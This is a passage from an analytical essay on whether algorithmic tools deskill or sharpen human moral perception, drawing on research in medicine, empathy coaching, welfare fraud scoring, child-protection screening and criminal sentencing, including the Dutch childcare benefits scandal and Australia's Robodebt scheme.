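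In one of Danaher's examples, which is almost identical to the benefits office case, an algorithm tells an official to refuse a claimant welfare because of possible fraud. If she doesn't understand the reason and can't second-guess it, Danaher says, she is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'". In the chain from noticing to acting, this is mainly a failure of owning. She might see the claimant's situation clearly as she clicks "confirm", although people who can't change an outcome may eventually stop looking.

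Danaher describes citizens who passively enjoy the benefits of automated government. This hardly fits the man whose payment stops, who was subject to the office's decisions long before it bought any software. When the caseworker simply approves what the software decides, the man loses somebody he can argue with.

Chan replies in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher needs to support the assumption that people will give in to the temptation to rely too much on AI. Hüholt and Szech's experiments give some reason to doubt it, since most participants who could have let an AI choose a charity for them chose one themselves. But they faced that choice only once, so the experiments don't show whether people would keep deciding for themselves if they faced it many times a day.

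### Individual skill or institutional power

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks Vallor looks for deskilling in the wrong place. He argues that she treats military virtue as a separate kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. If that were true, elected civilians would be unable to judge what an army does, and most soldiers would never become virtuous, because they see too little combat to form habits from it.

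Hovd's main example is one that Vallor also uses. In 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers to protect them. Hovd traces Thompson's courage partly to his life before the army. He had been a boy scout, was active in his church, and came from a family in Georgia that condemned the racism around them. Hovd thinks someone like Thompson could also supervise autonomous weapons well.

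Vallor can accept that Thompson's upbringing mattered. Her premise requires only that some of the skill is specific to the work, and she notes that compassion demands very different things in battle and in civilian life. A kind new caseworker may not know how a missed payment affects a family. Thompson also saw the massacre directly, whereas someone supervising hundreds of drones might have missed it, however good her character.

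Hovd's own explanation of deskilling starts from the fact that skills depend on their surroundings. When American basketball officials widened the area in front of the basket, very tall players became less dominant without becoming worse at what they did. Technology can similarly change what an institution can do, so that its members' moral understanding no longer fits its new abilities. Drones let the United States carry out more air strikes because each one required less money, fewer staff and less political risk. Each strike might resemble those of earlier wars, but living for years under armed aircraft is a different kind of harm, and no single operator is well placed to notice it. Hovd therefore thinks military leaders are more likely to suffer ethical deskilling than ordinary operators.

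Something similar could happen in welfare. A caseworker who suspends five payments a week can think about each household. If software suspends 5,000 overnight, each suspension may look as justified as before, but perhaps nobody will notice that hundreds of the households are on the same housing estate and that its food bank can't cope.

Vallor's best reply is that institutions act through people. She writes that sound rules and a commitment to human values won't prevent disaster if nobody can apply them "in morally expert ways". She also accepts that an army can deskill its officers without machines, by giving them decision trees and legal templates to follow. The two views are compatible but lead to different predictions. If Hovd is right, caseworkers should do as well as before once the office restores interviews and a manageable caseload, whereas on Vallor's view those who are out of practice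 will still do worse.

Other critics question whether soldiers are losing these virtues, or whether deskilling is the right word. Rebera and Wood (2025) think the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that martial virtues are still crucial to ethical decisions. But as long as those pilots choose their own targets, they get the practice that Vallor fears automation will remove. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* (*Journal of Military Ethics*) questions whether the concept of deskilling suits autonomous weapons, and objects that the debate confuses the soldier with the warrior.

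### Poor practice and freed time

Vallor's argument also assumes that people were learning something from the work they hand over, but much of that work was probably poor moral practice. A caseworker who spent her mornings checking dates on forms against a table mostly got better at checking dates. People can even become indifferent through repetition, as Ford's recall coordinator apparently did.

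Vallor considers a similar objection about war, where soldiers often have to make snap judgments in terrible conditions. She answers that keeping a military operation from descending into chaos still takes a remarkable amount of moral knowledge. A caseworker who opens a file to check a date may likewise find a note that the claimant's child is in hospital, and learn to look for such notes. Vallor would also limit automation to decisions that people consistently get badly wrong, and those decisions presumably taught them little. The objection therefore narrows her conclusion but does not refute it, because the loss of moral skill depends on which tasks an office automates.

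Automation could also give people more time for moral practice. Suppose a caseworker handles 40 claims a day at 12 minutes each, and software halves the time per claim. She saves four hours, enough to call 16 claimants for 15 minutes each. She would learn far more from those calls than from checking dates.

Vallor's best answer to this is her remark about market forces. A manager who has to cut costs may give the caseworker 80 claims instead of time to phone people. Danaher accepts that losing a miserable job could free people to exercise their agency elsewhere, but he expects machines to take over much of what they might do instead. Neither reply shows that freed time never goes to people. The manager decides who gets the four hours, which is closer to Hovd's explanation than to Vallor's.

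### Endoscopists with the software switched off

The best-known evidence that people can lose a skill after a machine takes over part of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors could not choose which patients to examine without it.

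The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months afterwards, all performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to gain experience of AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The effect remained after adjusting for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions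 seasonal variation and trends over time as possible factors.

A heavier workload is another possible explanation. The study includes 1,382 colonoscopies from the later period, counting those done with AI, which is about 74% more than from the earlier period. If the same doctors had to work much faster, they could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill. The missed growths seem to have been mostly less dangerous, because the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

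A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

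| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. Afterwards, they were no worse than before, but they showed no clear improvement once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

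The Norwegian study followed doctors for longer and took the AI away completely, but it doesn't rule out deskilling. Among the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a drop from 28% to about 23%. AI hadn't helped them, so perhaps they never relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14. Unlike the Norwegian doctors, the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI. They may have searched less actively on the days without it, which would be a change of habit rather than a loss of ability.

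### From polyps to people

Even a firm result about colonoscopies would offer only an analogy for moral perception. A doctor who misses an adenoma has failed to see something, but she may care about the patient as much as ever. Nobody knows whether concern for patients fades without practice, as a visual skill might.

Caseworkers also have more opportunities to practise than doctors. Doctors look for adenomas only at work, while a caseworker has to notice other people's needs at home, among friends and on the bus. This might protect her moral perception, unless noticing what a claimant needs is a specialised skill. However, a laboratory test can show a doctor whether the growth she removed was an adenoma, but nobody tells a caseworker which hardships she overlooked, so she could get worse without finding out.

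None of the arguments above is based on measurements of moral sensitivity in nurses, social workers, soldiers or students before and after they started using AI, so these arguments do not test the claim of lasting moral change.

### How to test the claim

Researchers could randomly assign 60 benefits offices to one of three arrangements for three years. In the first group, caseworkers would get no fraud score. In the second, they would see the score before opening the file. In the third, they would have to write their own assessment before seeing the score, so that they kept practising. All the offices would need the same caseload and interview rules, so that the study could separate the effect of the software from the institutional changes that concern Hovd.

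Every six months, starting before the software arrived, caseworkers would read unfamiliar files without scores and describe what mattered in each. Raters who didn't know which office a description came from would count the interests it mentioned and judge whether the caseworker's recommendation took them into account, much as researchers already do with dental students. The researchers should also slip invented claims into the ordinary workload, so that caseworkers don't know they are being tested, and record whether anyone asks about the children. At the end, all the offices would work without scores for three months, as the Norwegian doctors did without AI.

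If Vallor is right, caseworkers who saw the score first would fall further behind the group without scores each year, and would stay behind after the software was removed. The gap should be widest among new recruits, who had no earlier practice without scores, and smaller where caseworkers wrote their own assessment first.

Suppose caseworkers without scores notice an average of four out of six important interests in a file. If those who saw the score first also notice about four after three years, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than, say, a third of an interest, that would be strong evidence against Vallor's view for this kind of work. A small study that found no difference would not be strong evidence. If caseworkers noticed fewer interests with the score on the screen but as many as the others once it was gone, the score would have distracted them without deskilling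 them. If all three groups declined equally, the job itself would be the more likely cause.

The researchers would also have to keep testing people who quit. If the most perceptive caseworkers leave because they can't stand working with the score, those who remain will notice less on average, even though nobody has lost any skill.

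## Ways algorithms can make affected people more visible

People's moral perception may be patchy even without software. A caseworker with no fraud score might notice the two children of a polite claimant who reminds her of her brother, but overlook the children of a man who shouts at her. The worry that software erodes moral perception assumes that unaided perception is good. If it is this patchy, software might improve it, a possibility Vallor allowed for when she wrote about moral upskilling.

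### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom, the best-known critic of relying on our feelings for other people, defines empathy in *Against Empathy* (2014) as experiencing the world as others do, or at least as you think they do. He objects to empathy because it is biased, but he does not object to kindness or compassion. He told Book Club Babble that we feel empathy for people who look like us, who are attractive or who are our friends, and that it is very hard to feel it for people who disgust or frighten us. His later book compares empathy to a spotlight that makes us care about certain people here and now and leaves us blind to everyone else. He would prefer us to care about people without feeling their pain, and to reason about how to help them.

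The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes similar objections. Persson and Savulescu (2017) recount some of his evidence in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*. In one study, people who had read about a woman waiting for medical treatment overwhelmingly chose to move her ahead of anonymous patients in greater need. Other studies found that empathy led people to help only members of their own group.

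Doctors also judge pain unevenly. Boston University's *Reducing Disparities in Pain Management Requires ‘Multifaceted Approach’* cites many studies in which clinicians were more likely to dismiss, underestimate or undertreat pain in women, people of colour and poorer patients. Some clinicians believe that Black people feel less pain than white people. These patients are in the room with the doctor and can describe their pain, so closeness alone does not guarantee moral perception.

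Bloom also says that empathy favours one person over many. This criticism has weaker support, because the identifiable victim effect, the usual evidence for it, has failed to replicate.

Persson and Savulescu accept that empathy is biased but don't think we would be better off without it. They point out that compassion has the same biases, and that merely knowing someone is suffering may not move us to help, since con men and torturers also understand their victims well. They also define empathy differently, as imagining what another person feels, which we can do deliberately. A caseworker could remind herself that a claimant's rudeness doesn't make eviction any less bad for him, and then try to imagine how it would feel to him. Persson and Savulescu concede that she would probably still care less about him than about someone she liked.

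Their account also suggests what empathy can add to a score. They argue that you can adequately imagine someone's pain only if you have felt something similar. A caseworker who once waited for late wages can use that memory to imagine what a suspension on Friday would mean for the claimant, such as having to ask his landlord for another week. A score calculated from the dates of his reports contains no information about these effects. The caseworker might imagine them wrongly, and she would have to ask him to find out.

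Bloom could reply that the caseworker only needs to understand the claimant's situation, not share his distress. For the benefits office, this disagreement matters less than the shared view that reason, rather than a claimant's personal appeal, should guide her concern. Software might help with that.

### Pain that the standard grade missed

Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, and the grade influences who gets treatment such as a knee replacement. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. This could be because something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or because the standard grade misses damage that hurts. The computer scientist Jure Leskovec and colleagues at several universities tested the second explanation, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

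The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported. Software trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would have learned to miss the damage that radiologists miss. In the 1,295 patients set aside for the final test, radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%.

Suppose that Black patients report 10 points more pain than others on average. If we compare only patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap is still about 9 points. If we compare patients with the same algorithmic score, it is just under 6. The researchers found similar results for patients with lower incomes and less education. The algorithm's advantage was smaller when the researchers removed minority patients from the training data than when they trained it on equally many patients from mixed backgrounds.

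Here a number makes suffering more visible, which counts against the idea that representing people as numbers always hides them. However, the algorithm learned about the pain from patients' own reports, and a doctor who believed those reports would need the algorithm less. It would be most useful where doctors hear a complaint but give it too little weight. The study did not test whether doctors who see the new score take Black patients more seriously or refer more of them for surgery.

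### Kinder messages

Another kind of software gives people feedback on how they respond to someone in distress. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested a program called HAILEY with 300 users of TalkLife, an online peer-support platform for mental health. After a short training in empathy, each participant wrote replies to ten real posts. For 139 randomly chosen participants, HAILEY could suggest changes to their replies, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!". A separate program then rated how much empathy each reply expressed, from 0 to 6.

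| Participants | Without HAILEY | With HAILEY |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Those who found it hard to write replies | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| Those who did not | 1.60 | 1.79 |

Empathy scores were 19.6% higher with HAILEY, a modest gain of 0.29 points on a six-point scale. Among participants who found writing hard, scores were 38.9% higher, which nearly closed the gap with everyone else. When other TalkLife users compared replies, they preferred the ones written with HAILEY 47% of the time and the ones written without it 37% of the time.

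It is less clear whether HAILEY made anyone more perceptive. A participant could improve a reply by clicking "Replace" without thinking any further about the person who would read it, and most of those who used the suggestions inserted them directly instead of rewording them (65% compared with 18%). One participant complained that the feedback "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing", so some suggestions would have sounded empathic but been untrue. But another wrote that she had realised she tended to jump to advice before showing empathy, which suggests that what she paid attention to had changed. Sharma and colleagues measured only the empathy people expressed, and did not have participants write without HAILEY afterwards.

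A later experiment, *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), did test people without help. In it, 968 Americans each held three text conversations with a language model that played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job. Some participants got feedback from an AI coach between conversations, then wrote their next replies by themselves. Coaching raised their scores by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for two short instructional videos. About 22% of coached participants improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those who got no feedback. Coached participants rarely copied the coach's full suggested phrases, so they had learned more than its wording.

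They may still have learned mainly how to express concern. How empathic people considered themselves was almost unrelated to how empathic their messages were. Kumar and colleagues call this a "silent empathy effect", meaning that people feel for someone but don't show it. If they are right, the warmth of a message is poor evidence of how much of the other person's distress its writer noticed.

Self-ratings may be an unreliable measure of what people notice, though. Participants rated themselves as having clearly shown understanding in 87% of cases, but the language models that scored the conversations gave that rating in only 9%. Some people who believed they felt empathy may not have been paying much attention.

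Coached participants learned, among other skills, to ask their partners to say more about what had happened and how they felt. This could improve moral perception indirectly. For example, a caseworker who asks a claimant why his reports were late may find out that his employer paid him on the wrong day. Even if she learned to ask only as a technique, she would then know something about him that isn't in the file.

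### Doctors who no longer have to type

Doctors often have to look at a screen and type while a patient is talking. "Ambient scribes" are AI systems that record the conversation and draft the medical note, which should leave the doctor freer to attend to the patient. Several recent randomised trials have tested them, but mostly measured their effects on doctors.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 outpatient doctors used one of two AI scribes or worked as usual for two months. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors in both scribe groups also reported less burnout and a lighter workload. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* adds that doctors felt the tools helped them engage with patients, but they knew they were using a scribe and may have expected it to help. The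 main outcomes did not include patients' own views. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), a trial register entry, describes a separate analysis of those views.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) came a little closer to measuring attention to patients. Among 66 practitioners in Wisconsin, the scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day. The trial's burnout score combined exhaustion with "interpersonal disengagement". The disengagement questions, which come from *A Brief Instrument to Assess Both Burnout and Professional Fulfillment in Physicians* (Trockel, Bohman and colleagues, 2017), cover empathy and connectedness with others, particularly patients and colleagues. The combined score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to *Ambient Documentation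 Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, but it would also have fallen if practitioners had only been less tired.

Afshar and Baumann also report interviews in which clinicians described focusing more on the patient, and patients described their clinicians as more present and attentive. Only 20 of the 856 patients invited took part, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 160 clinicians, but it was designed to compare two scribes on burnout and efficiency, not to show whether having a scribe makes doctors more attentive.

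More direct measurements come from non-randomised studies. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers sat in on 169 consultations in Singapore and timed how long the doctor looked at the patient. Doctors looked at the patient for 77.1% of the visit with an AI scribe and 69.6% without one, a difference of about 50 seconds in an 11-minute visit. The nine doctors were experienced users who chose which sessions were observed, so other doctors might benefit less.

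Patients don't always notice a difference when clinicians use an AI scribe. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 82.0% of emergency patients gave the top rating for listening when the clinician used a scribe, compared with 76.6% without one, but they were no more likely to recommend the department. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, compared 535 Dutch consultations from before and after doctors got a scribe and found no change in patients' ratings. Almost all the doctors said they had barely typed during consultations even before they got the scribe.

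The Dutch study also shows how a scribe could narrow attention. Notes written with it contained about 20% fewer symptoms but more about examination findings and treatment plans. One doctor became less inclined to make small talk because it made the summaries less accurate. During small talk, a patient might mention that she has nobody at home to look after her. Another doctor said that summarising was part of clinical reasoning and that this could be lost.

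Scribes may nevertheless help with the partiality that worries Bloom. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an interview study, doctors reported being better able to empathise with "heart-sink" patients, who arrive with a long list of complaints and whom doctors dread seeing. Some of the bias in whom doctors care about may therefore come from a lack of time. However, this is the doctors' own account, and nobody checked it with the patients.

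Employers can also use the time that AI scribes save for other purposes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that clinicians who adopted scribes saw about 0.5 more patients a week.

### Opening a case or closing it

The knee algorithm gives a doctor information about her patient's pain, HAILEY directs a writer's attention to the reader's feelings, and an AI scribe lets a doctor look up from the keyboard. In each case, someone still has to respond to a person, and the tool gives them more information or more time to do it. By contrast, a caseworker who sees a score of 82 in red has a recommendation and a reason to move on to the next claim.

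This difference depends partly on how people use the software. A doctor could refuse a patient surgery because the knee algorithm predicts little pain, even though it leaves more than half of the racial gap unexplained. A benefits office could instead treat a score of 82 as a reason to phone the claimant. Some child-protection workers have corrected a risk score after looking further into a family's situation.

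The office could also change what its software predicts. A fraud score estimates the risk to the office, but a similar model could estimate which claimants would miss their rent if their payments stopped. Suppose 100 claimants score above 75 for fraud and the caseworker has time to phone 20 of them. With a hardship estimate beside each score, she could call the 20 most likely to miss their rent instead of those whose names or neighbourhoods feel familiar. She would then learn things about their circumstances that neither score contains.

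To build such a model, the office would first have to ask people what happened after it suspended their payments, as the knee researchers relied on patients' reports of pain. It would also have to watch for claimants whose hardship does not appear in its records. A man who borrows from his sister to pay the rent would get a low hardship score, and the caseworker might be less likely to call him than if she had no score.

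## Evidence from welfare offices, courts and child protection

Staff in a benefits office can stop seeing claimants as individuals even without software. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky explained how this happens in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which covers teachers, police officers, social workers and other public employees who deal with citizens directly and have some discretion over what happens to them. Many take the job to help people but have too many cases and too little time, so they develop routines, sort people into types and put their effort into those who are easiest to help. Lipsky argued that these routines, taken together, are the policy that citizens actually experience.

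The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis added computers to this account in 2002. A street-level official meets the citizen and decides. A "screen-level" official enters data into a computer, which then largely settles the outcome. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, such as the Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines at the time, software decides ordinary cases without an official. Discretion now belongs to the lawyers and programmers who turn a statute into code, and they never meet the student or the driver. Bauman had described a similar separation in offices without computers.

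In the two best-documented welfare scandals, people further up than the official at the screen made many of the choices that mattered.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can get an allowance in advance, which the tax authority may later reclaim. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model that gave applications a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials did not learn why it had flagged an application.

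The score determined only whom officials examined. The size of the debts came from the authority's strict reading of the law, under which a parent who could not prove part of her costs could lose the whole allowance. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not show that she had paid €500 of her own contribution had to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. If the authority also decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, she could not repay in instalments.

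Fraud teams, not the model, picked out some of the victims. They stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used, and they assumed that about 80% of such a group were cheating. They often stopped payments before asking for evidence, and then did not say which document was missing. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised well over 30,000. Many faced debts of tens of thousands of euros.

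People who had looked at individual cases did raise the alarm. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned a month later.

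Automation bias explains little of this. Some officials may have trusted a high score too readily, but the authority understood the law to require reclaiming the full sum, so even an official who read a mother's letter and felt for her would have had to do so. Under such a rule, looking closely at a family only makes an official's work more distressing, which could plausibly erode moral perception over the years. However, the committee investigated what the authority had done and did not measure what its staff noticed.

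### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared the income that people on benefits reported every fortnight with tax office figures for longer periods, usually a year. If a person didn't explain a discrepancy, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman has no work for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports zero income and receives benefits. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns A$26,000 that year. The system spreads this evenly over the year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and calculates a debt. She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from an employer she left years ago.

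Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission about sons who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

Before the scheme, compliance officers examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for missing details. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. The first letters left out the phone number of the team that handled these debts and directed people to a website instead. Most people who received a letter therefore never had an officer handle their case.

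Some staff noticed the harm anyway. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department to warn that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. She cared what happened to the claimants, but she had no power to stop the letters.

Officials who had that power also received other warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. In 2018 a law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. Unlike the dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, who avoided a fact they could have learned with one click, these officials already had the advice.

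Officers had sometimes averaged income before 2015, so the error predated the software. The software let the government repeat it hundreds of thousands of times without anyone phoning an employer. The people who chose to do this wanted budget savings and had reason to doubt that the method was legal.

### Do officials follow the machine?

Neither scandal shows whether officials defer too much to automated advice when they have a person's file in front of them. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants chose which of several teachers would not have their contract renewed. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it.

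In the first experiment, 605 members of the public followed the algorithm's advice no more than the expert's. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more willing to act on an unfavourable prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence", and it occurred whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

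The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which was in the news shortly before the experiment, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not vary what participants knew about the scandal. Comparing the algorithm with a human expert also does not show whether people relied too much on both.

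*'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not change their trust. An officer who does this is hard to mislead with a bad recommendation, but his prejudices also go uncorrected when the recommendation is good. In the benefits office, a score of 82 might do the most harm to a claimant the caseworker already distrusts.

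### What call screeners knew about families

The most detailed evidence about real decisions comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from public records. The tool marks the most worrying cases for mandatory investigation, and only a supervisor can overrule it.

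A technical fault made some of the first scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to find out whether workers followed the number on the screen. They calculated the correct scores and compared families whose displayed scores were similar. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. After investigators visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the workers had noticed danger that the displayed scores understated.

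The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the top range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They investigated 66% of the families the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. So they noticed children in danger more reliably than they noticed parents under undeserved suspicion.

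De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers still heard the call, could open the original records (which were correct even when the score was not), and had learned to judge such cases before the tool existed. Newer workers may differ. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without the scores. Vallor would predict this, but it doesn't show that the newer workers overlooked more, because a decision can match a score for good reasons.

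Cheng, Stapleton and their colleagues (2022) sat with the workers and asked them to think aloud. One caseworker had a report that a mother of four used drugs. The caseworker considered the score of 11 low, but she recommended an investigation because some of the children were young, one had missed school and several had serious dental problems. One or two of these facts would not have been enough. In another case, the score was 20, the maximum, but the child was already in custody, so visiting the family would have been no use.

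Workers also knew where the data came from. The tool can count a family's use of public mental health services, but it has no record of a richer family's visits to a private therapist. Several workers said that neighbours and professionals report Black families too readily. A summary by the research lab GroupLens quotes one worker who looked at criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant.

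The researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated every family that scored 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) corrected the figures after the county supplied better data.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
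|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers' gap was far smaller than the tool's would have been, but hardly smaller than their own before the tool arrived, so they mostly kept the tool from widening it. The correction also reversed a claim about accuracy. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original analysis but 2 points less accurate in the new one, and Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

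The interviews make it plausible that knowledge about families narrowed the gap, though they can't prove it. Critics object that call screeners should not have to do this work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that the tool has made decisions more complicated and left workers to repair its biases. It also cites the concern that risk scoring draws attention away from the social conditions that bring poor families to an agency's notice. For example, a caseworker may notice a child's bad teeth without asking why the family has no dentist.

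### Judges and risk scores

Judges have more freedom than hotline workers to ignore a score, and they see the defendant in person. Virginia gives its judges an estimate of the risk that a convicted person will offend again, and recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk nonviolent offenders. Judges often reject this recommendation, perhaps partly because some areas have had few treatment programmes. In 2016, fewer than half of the low-risk offenders got an alternative, according to research by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan.

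Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores changed the sentences judges gave, but they detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version, they reported longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Judges departed from the tool most clearly with young defendants, whom they systematically treated leniently despite their high risk scores. Those scores are high because young people reoffend more. A judge can believe the prediction and still think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a man of 40, or has more to lose from prison, neither of which the tool estimates. The leniency is a mistake if reoffending is the only measure, but judges may equally have been giving weight to something else about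 the defendant that matters.

The same discretion disadvantaged Black defendants. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that Virginia's judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. In Kentucky, judges rejected recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities in pretrial release grew.

Judges sometimes barely look at risk scores. The philosopher Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time". Pruss attributed this to institutional factors rather than a dislike of machines: counties prepared sentencing reports differently, the state had weakened the tool after years of protest, and judges had learned little about it. The sociologist Angèle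 Christin, who observed American courts, likewise found that legal professionals often bypassed risk scores. A tool that judges ignore can't dull their moral perception, but ignoring it doesn't show that they are attending to the defendant, because they may just be following older habits.

### Two Colorado counties

Two recent studies of child protection in Colorado give more direct evidence of what officials pay attention to, because the researchers had records of what teams discussed. Both of the counties studied use a tool like Allegheny's, which gives a score from 1 to 20 based on a family's history, and teams of social workers decide together whom to investigate.

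Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County that covered 207 reports, some of which came with a risk score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and were supposed to look at the score only after a first discussion. They welcomed scores that matched their own assessment and ignored mid-range scores. Some made a game of guessing the score. When a score contradicted their assessment, they usually explained it away by citing information the tool could not take into account, such as a recent divorce or a new stepfather.

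High scores changed only two decisions. In one, the team had planned to take no action on a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, a member reconsidered some unexplained cuts on the child. In the other, a score of 20 led a worker to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the family. The scores made people look again at what they had already read, although they contained no information about the cuts or the new allegation. The teams knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

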